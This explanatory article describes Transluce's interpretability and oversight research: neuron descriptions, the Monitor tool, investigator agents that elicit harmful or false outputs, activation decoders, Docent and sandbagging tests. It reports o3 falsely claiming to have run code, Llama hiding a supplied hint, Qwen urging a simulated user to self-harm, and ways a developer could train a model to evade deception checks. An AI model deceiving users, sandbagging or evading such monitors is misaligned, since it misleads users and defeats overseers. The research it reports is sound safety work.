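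The average score of the best candidate description rose smoothly with the number of candidates, though the gains shrank quickly. A formula fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the results for 26 to 50. To reach high scores with fewer candidates, the team fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on its own best descriptions. The original model needed about 150 candidates to match the fine-tuned model's score with 50. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because the candidates became too similar.

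For comparison, one author described 100 neurons by hand, trying about three descriptions per neuron, and could see the simulator's scores and revise. On new text, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, with the automatic description scoring higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. The human had far fewer attempts, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o-mini is better at working out what a neuron does. But the founders' argument relies on attempts being cheap. The author took six hours, and at that rate, describing one end of every neuron would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. The automatic method cost about $21,000 for both ends, or 4.6 cents per neuron, not counting the cost of running Llama to find the exemplars.

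The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as an explainer, and it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. A model can therefore describe the neurons of another model its own size, which gives some support to the claim that explainers can keep up with the models they explain. But the study covers only one small subject model, so it doesn't test the problem OpenAI found with larger models.

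### When the explainer is opaque too

A problem with using one language model to explain another is that nobody fully understands the explainer either. It could write a plausible but wrong explanation, and a person who can't read the subject model's neurons wouldn't notice.

In 2024, one could reply that people don't need to understand the explainer if they can test what it writes. A description that predicts activations on new text is useful however the explainer arrived at it. This is a good reply, and scientists accept hypotheses from human colleagues on similar terms. But in Transluce's method, testing a description depends on the simulator, which is also a language model. Choi and colleagues trained the simulator on descriptions from an explainer, then trained a new explainer on the descriptions that the simulator scored highest. They acknowledge that the simulator could learn to use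 patterns in the wording that mean nothing to people, and so give high scores to descriptions that people find less useful.

They checked for this by scoring the same 100 neurons with a larger Llama model that they had not trained for the task. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but by less (0.38 against 0.34), and on 65 neurons instead of 75. So the result doesn't depend entirely on the trained simulator. Having people predict the activations from the descriptions would be a more direct check. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting such predictions to train future simulators.

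Descriptions that are too broad can also score well, because the score uses only a few random excerpts, as did the OpenAI score that Huang and colleagues criticized. After trying the descriptions in Monitor, Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score that measures precision.

Other researchers have since worked on this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2025, introduces five scores that take less compute than earlier ones, including one that tests how changing a unit affects the model's output. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses agents to describe neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The agents split a broad description into separate meanings, then revise each one using the neuron's activations.

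### Monitor and the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11

Monitor is a chat window for Llama-3.1-8B that also shows which neurons were involved in an answer. It looks up the neurons' descriptions in the database. Because an answer can involve far more neurons than a person would want to read about, a second AI system groups related ones. Users can then suppress or strengthen a whole group and see how the answer changes.

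In the best-known example, a language model says that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11, a common mistake among models in 2024. Steinhardt included it in his December 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*. When Llama makes this mistake in Monitor, the active neurons include groups with descriptions about the September 11 attacks and about Bible verses. This suggests an explanation, because 9.11 comes after 9.8 when the numbers are read as dates or as verses. When the user suppresses these neurons, Llama correctly answers that 9.8 is larger.

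This is stronger evidence than a description alone, because changing the neurons changed the answer. Showing that the model had confused decimals with verses would require further tests. Suppressing an equal number of other neurons should not fix the answer. With the original neurons suppressed, the model should still say that 9.11 is larger than 9.1. If it doesn't, the change may only have made it avoid choosing 9.11.

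The labels are also uncertain. Choi and colleagues report that some "bible" neurons activate on text unrelated to the Bible. A neuron might respond to any two numbers with a mark between them, but most strongly to verse references. Its exemplars would then all be verse references, and the explainer would get no examples of the other text. The team also found that the neurons with the most influence on an answer are often not near their maximum activation, so a description based on the strongest exemplars may not fit what they are doing in that answer.

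A reader of the letter used Monitor on another mistake. When asked how many "rs" are in "berry", Llama answered zero. The active neurons included a group about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed that group, Llama correctly answered two. The reader could also test the rupee explanation without changing any neurons, by asking about "the letter r" instead. A correct count would make the explanation more convincing. Monitor may be most useful as a quick source of hypotheses that people can test by other means.

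### Investigator agents

The third tool studies a model's outward behavior. The user specifies a behavior, and a second model, trained for the task, looks for prompts that produce it. Transluce released a first version at the launch. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025), presented at ICML, describes the full method. Xiang Lisa Li of Stanford and Neil Chowdhury of MIT and Transluce are equal first authors, and Schwettmann is sixth of seven.

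Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, but getting a response to a given prompt only requires running the model. The team therefore collected many ordinary prompts and the subject model's responses, then trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. In the next stage, the investigator proposed several prompts for each target response and was trained to favor the ones that made that response more likely.

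After that stage, the investigator tends to rely on a single strategy. For example, it could get a model to write "over the lazy dog" by telling it to repeat those words or by giving it the first half of the sentence. An investigator that learns to ask for repetition may never try anything else, and such requests reveal little about the model. Li and colleagues therefore trained the investigator several more times, each time penalizing the kinds of prompts it had already found. They also rewarded prompts that read like natural language, because earlier automatic methods often produced gibberish.

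For behaviors that can't be defined by an exact sentence, a second model judges whether a response fits a written description. The team used this to look for common misconceptions, such as the belief that the color red angers bulls. The investigator asked how matadors provoke bulls, without mentioning red, and Llama replied that the cape's movement and color stimulate the bull's instinct to chase and attack.

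The table gives the share of targets for which at least one of 25 prompts worked on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Target behaviors | After the first training stage | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (3,600) | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| Behaviors from a manual of mental disorders (3,804) | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| Harmful requests (50) | 42% | 98% |

The "85% hallucination rate" in the paper's abstract is the share of misconceptions for which the investigator could find a prompt that elicited them, not the share of Llama's answers that are false. The later stages of training added little on the first two tasks but made a large difference on harmful requests, which Llama had been trained to refuse. The judge on the first two tasks was Llama-3.1-8B itself, so a model prone to a misconception was also deciding whether its answers supported it.

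Prompts found on one model worked less well on others. Prompts for harmful requests succeeded on 98% of targets for a larger Llama model, but on at most 28% for GPT-4o and 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the team replaced the real user conversations in the first stage of training with synthetic ones, the figures fell to at most 8% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude. An outsider who can't train an investigator directly on a closed model may miss much of what the model can do, so a low success rate is weak evidence that the model is safe.

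The opacity objection is weaker here than it is for neuron descriptions, because anyone can check whether an investigator's prompt produces a false statement by running it and reading the answer. A failed search is harder to interpret, because there may still be a prompt that the investigator missed.

### When developers can see the test

Another reader of Transluce's letter objected that the public "will Goodhart any metric you hand over to it". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A developer could download an open-source investigator, train its model on every prompt the investigator finds, and repeat until the investigator finds nothing. The results would look the same whether the model had become safer or had only learned to handle that investigator's style of prompt.

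The founders' answer has to come from openness, since they wanted auditing tools that respond to public feedback. If the tools are public, other people can find their blind spots and improve them. Investigator agents also have an advantage over a fixed list of questions, because evaluators can retrain them on each new model and push them to try new strategies. But a developer can do the same retraining in private, usually with far more computing power than a nonprofit.

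The reader suggested instead that Transluce run the evaluation as a service, so that it would know how many times a lab had attempted the test. Passing on the first attempt means more than passing on the fortieth. This is hard to combine with releasing everything, since a lab with its own copy can practice unseen. A compromise would be to publish the method but keep some target behaviors and trained investigators private until after the test. Outsiders could still check how the evaluation works, but they would have to trust the evaluator about the private part until then.

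The problem could be worse for tools that look inside a model. Schwettmann and Steinhardt wanted to combine the launch tools so that users could search for cases where neurons related to deception are active but the output shows no sign of deception. That would be a valuable warning, but if a developer trained the model to avoid triggering it, the model might still deceive people without activating the neurons that the tool checks.

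## Transluce in 2025 and 2026: trained assistants, evaluations and Schwettmann's part in them

MAIA ran on a general-purpose model, GPT-4V, so it was limited by GPT-4V's ability at interpretability. In 2025 Transluce's researchers began training models specifically to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The answers are easy to check. If an assistant predicts from a model's activations what the model will do next, researchers can run the model to see whether the prediction was right, so they can produce as much training data as they can pay for.

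Schwettmann co-wrote the two main papers on this approach, both from late 2025. Those papers build on LatentQA, a method from 2024. Steinhardt co-wrote the LatentQA paper and Transluce's related paper *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025), but Schwettmann is not an author of either.

### What a chatbot assumes about its user

Chatbots make guesses about their users. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks about the exchange rate with the dollar, a model may assume the person is French and answer in euros. Such guesses are often useful, but a model could also give worse answers to people who seem unlikely to check them. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues trained decoders to read these guesses from the activations of two Llama models. Schwettmann is the third of the paper's four authors.

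The team wanted to know what the model assumes, which may differ from the truth. They asked it follow-up questions, such as where to renew a driver's license, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge what each answer assumed. Directions to an office in Tokyo, for example, counted toward "Japanese". They called the average over several answers the model's revealed belief.

The team wrote training examples covering 80 user attributes. In one, the system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The team kept an example only if the model's answers showed the intended assumption more strongly than they did without the system prompt. This removed cases where the model would have made the same assumption anyway, as it often does that the user's country is the United States. For the smaller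 Llama, the team kept 78,964 of 399,232 candidates.

The decoder is a copy of the subject model with some extra trained weights. It receives activations from the user's message only, followed by a question about the user. It can't read the answer from the system prompt, so it has to infer it from the system prompt's effect on the activations on later words.

The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey. The decoder for the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, which is the more relevant figure because the decoder is meant to report what Llama assumes. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the decoder was right about the true gender 47% of the time, while asking directly was right 26% or 6% of the time,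 depending on the format. Always giving the same answer would probably be right about half the time, so this decoder seems to beat asking mainly because asking works so badly. On the synthetic data, asking Llama with multiple-choice options often worked well.

A decoder could also pick up on something that accompanies an assumption but doesn't affect the model's behavior. To test for this, Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and put them back into Llama. Llama's own answers usually changed too with a decoder that read all of its layers, but changed much less with one that read a single middle layer. The two decoders had been about equally good at reading assumptions, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a decoder has found what drives the behavior.

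The team then tried a change that didn't depend on the decoder. They identified 14 neurons linked to France, 26 to India and 8 to South Korea, and strengthened each group in turn. Llama became more likely to name that country as the user's, and the decoder's answers shifted the same way, even though it hadn't been trained on such edits. This is the study's best evidence that the decoder's answers reflect what is happening inside Llama.

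The training data is less convincing, because the system prompts often state the attribute outright. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes (simple classifiers that read activations) trained on stated or stereotypical cues transfer poorly to the assumptions a model forms in natural conversation. Probes trained on natural assumptions did much better in both settings. Transluce's decoder is more flexible than a probe and partly transferred to PRISM, but one trained on real conversations might do better.

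### Predictive Concept Decoders

That decoder is as opaque as the model it reads. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) added a step that people can inspect. Schwettmann is the fourth of five authors.

Their system has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder has 32,768 directions in activation space, which the team calls concepts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it keeps the 16 concepts that match the activations $\mathbf{a}$ most strongly and discards the rest:

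$$\mathbf{a}' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ give each concept a score, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector. The decoder, which is also a modified copy of Llama-3.1-8B, gets only these vectors and a question. The encoder never sees the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions. A person who doubts an answer can look up the active concepts, which the team labeled with Transluce's 2024 method for describing neurons.

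Most of the training needs no labels. The team cut web text into 48-token passages and divided each into three equal parts. Llama processes the first two parts, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. Suppose the second part is about a jury returning to a courtroom. The decoder doesn't receive those words, but if the active concepts include trials and verdicts, it can give "guilty" a higher probability. Training therefore favors concepts that help predict the text that follows. Afterward, the team froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about user attributes.

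On attributes left out of that training, the system did about as well as a decoder that read all the activations, so limiting it to 16 concepts per token barely reduced its performance. On harder tasks the results were mixed. In one test, the researchers disguised harmful requests so that Llama would comply, then asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. With one disguise, the decoder identified the harmful request half the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. With another, the decoder did more than three times as well when the team gave it the full activations instead of the 16 concepts per token.

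In a second test, the team asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked about shortcuts afterward, Llama tended to invent a mathematical trick. The decoders revealed the hint far more often, and the version without the bottleneck again did best. Llama must have used the hint, because it couldn't answer without it, but the decoders might have detected only that the prompt contained one. Adding hints to questions that Llama can answer without them would be one way to check.

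The bottleneck lets people check the decoder, but it sometimes hurts performance. The version with the bottleneck improved with more training data and caught up on some tasks. However, its concepts stopped improving much after about 100 million tokens, and those from sparse autoencoders overtook them. Sparse autoencoders are a standard tool for finding concepts, trained to reconstruct a model's activations. When the team trained some of them to preserve the model's output instead, they leveled off too, so the training objective is probably the cause.

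The team also used the concepts to check a surprising answer from the decoder. Llama's refusals of harmful requests typically refer to the user's safety. But when the team asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, its answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts.

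This is weak support. The same description also covers periods and references to future events, so the concept could be active on many harmless sentences. Most of the requests were about crimes, so legal concepts might be active whether or not they cause the refusal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test why a refusal happened, but one could start by suppressing the concept and checking whether Llama still refuses.

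Their other example is stronger because the Monitor experiment on decimal comparisons had already provided that step. When Llama got these comparisons wrong, date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time.

### Neurons, circuits and larger models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the method behind the France neurons. Transluce first released the work in November 2025, and Schwettmann is the last of four authors. The method looks for a circuit, a small set of units that together produce a behavior. Many researchers had thought neurons were too hard to interpret for this purpose and used sparse autoencoders instead, which require extra training and only approximate the original model.

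One task was to choose the right verb after phrases like "The athlete that the managers", where "like" is correct and "likes" is not. Let $m$ be the strength of the model's preference for the right verb. To test a circuit $C$, the team sets every other neuron to its average value and measures how much of the preference remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

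Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all candidate neurons averaged. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.95. The reverse test averages the circuit's neurons instead, which should remove the preference. Circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, roughly matching sparse autoencoders. Much of the improvement came from measuring neurons before the layer mixes their outputs, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

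The team also studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the step from city to state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

A small circuit is easier to study, but its neurons may still be hard to describe. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire say that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable", against the common view that they are too complex to study directly. Transluce's circuits support the claim that neurons are sparse, but its experience with descriptions, such as Monitor's unreliable "bible" labels, gives less support to the claim that they can be described concisely.

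In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn toward pragmatic work that it would judge by progress on concrete problems. Transluce's decoder research is similar in spirit. Huang and colleagues claim only that their concepts are a useful summary for people and for the decoder, not that they are the true structure of Llama's representations.

These studies used fairly small models. In August 2026 Transluce published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, which its *Research* page lists with other work on training models for oversight. An activation oracle, too, is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A trillion-parameter model is more than ten times the size of the larger Llama in the user study.

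### Testing how models behave

Transluce also studies models through what they say and do. In April 2025 it published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model before its release. Transluce found that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no way to do so, and made up elaborate justifications when users questioned it.

Finding such patterns means reading many transcripts, and AI agents can produce very long ones. Transluce built Docent to help with this. Schwettmann (2025) calls it an "agent debugger" in her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, published that November. A user gives Docent a set of transcripts and a rough description of a behavior, such as sycophancy. Docent turns the description into a detailed rubric for deciding whether each transcript shows the behavior, and experts can review the rubric.

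Transluce gives an example on 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, *3b1b Talent*. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. Using Docent, Transluce found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases, compared with 29% for the older one, and that the instructions didn't include a time limit. Time-outs are a plausible explanation for the drop. Comparing the models on tasks both finished would show whether time-outs account for all of it.

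According to Manifund's fundraising page *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, developers have used Transluce's systems to align models like Claude 4, and others have used them to improve agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

### Schwettmann's case since 2025

In her talk, Schwettmann still wants oversight to keep pace with AI capabilities, but she proposes a different way to do it. In 2024 she stressed that automated methods improve as general models improve. Now she wants "specialized oversight agents" trained on large amounts of safety data. She also says much less about what happens inside models, and mainly asks how close a deployed system is to failing and which changes would bring it closer. She takes this question from Richard Cook's principles for complex systems, one of which is that people need close contact with failure to run a system without failures.

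Schwettmann describes several problems that better interpretability tools would not solve. People disagree about what counts as sycophancy, so someone has to define the behavior first. Researchers then have to find the situations that produce it and estimate how often those situations arise in real use. An investigator agent can help by finding prompts that make a model misbehave, but researchers can't tell much from those prompts about how often real users would write anything like them. To estimate that, she suggests measuring behavior on real user data or building realistic simulated users.

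She also explains how Transluce searches for rare behaviors. An investigator agent learns from rewards, so if a model misbehaves once in a million replies, almost every attempt earns nothing and the agent can't tell which prompts are getting closer. Transluce therefore uses a second model, $q$, to write replies $y$ that show the behavior, and calculates how likely the subject model $p$ would have been to write them in response to prompt $x$. If all of $q$'s replies show the behavior, this gives a lower bound on its probability:

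$$\log p(\text{behavior} \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\right]$$

Suppose $q$ writes one of two harmful replies, each half the time, and the subject model would write each of them once in 10,000 tries. The right-hand side is $\log(0.0001/0.5)$, so the behavior has a probability of at least 0.02%. If a new prompt triples the chance of each reply, the bound rises to 0.06%. A hundred ordinary samples would probably include neither reply for either prompt, but the agent is still rewarded for the improvement. In one case from the talk, an investigator found a conversation in which the model Qwen told a simulated depressed user to injure themselves.

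### The lab and its funding

Schwettmann was still Transluce's chief scientist in 2026. The projects she and Steinhardt offer through MATS include trained interpretability tools, more reliable AI judges for Docent, and search across large collections of agent transcripts.

By November 2026 Transluce had three lines of research: training models for oversight, evaluations, and investigations of incidents involving AI agents on the public internet. The investigations drew attention in September 2026 with reports on agents that had used aggressive methods on websites, including government ones, but Schwettmann did not co-author those reports.

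*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), which Steinhardt wrote alone, sets out a long-term plan for the first line of work. It proposes an oversight assistant, an AI system trained to answer people's questions about another model. The assistant would learn by predicting the results of experiments on that model, each written as a short Python program.

One of his programs tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. It takes a description of a type of task, generates 20 such tasks, and runs the subject model on each one with and without a label saying that this is a safety evaluation. Another AI model rates the answers from 0 to 10. The program then prints "true" if the label lowered the average rating by more than 1.5 points and "false" otherwise, followed by the description. An assistant trained on many such printouts could be given "true"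 and predict the description that follows, thereby suggesting where the model sandbags. A person could then run the program to check.

Transluce is aiming for about 100,000 programs based on published research, with 10,000 inputs each. It plans to start with perhaps 10,000 training examples for a single task and scale up only if the early results are good.

Steinhardt writes that this training data "can never be 'wrong'", because it records what happened when the programs ran. But a program can still measure the wrong thing. If the rating model scores long answers higher and the label makes answers shorter, the program will report sandbagging where there is none, and the assistant will learn to predict that mistake. A reader commenting on *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, a Transluce post from January 2026, raised the related problem of how to train an assistant on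 cases that are hard to verify, such as cheating that fools expert programmers.

Transluce's case for outside evaluation also depends on its independence from AI companies. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. It received nothing from AI developers as organizations. The policy rules out funding that gives a donor editorial control and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

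These rules address direct influence, but not Transluce's reliance on donors whose wealth may depend on the companies it evaluates. If many Anthropic employees stopped giving after a critical report, Transluce could lose almost a third of its income without anyone breaking a rule. Transluce publishes the percentages, so readers can at least take that into account. As of November 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if both Transluce and the developer disclose the payment.
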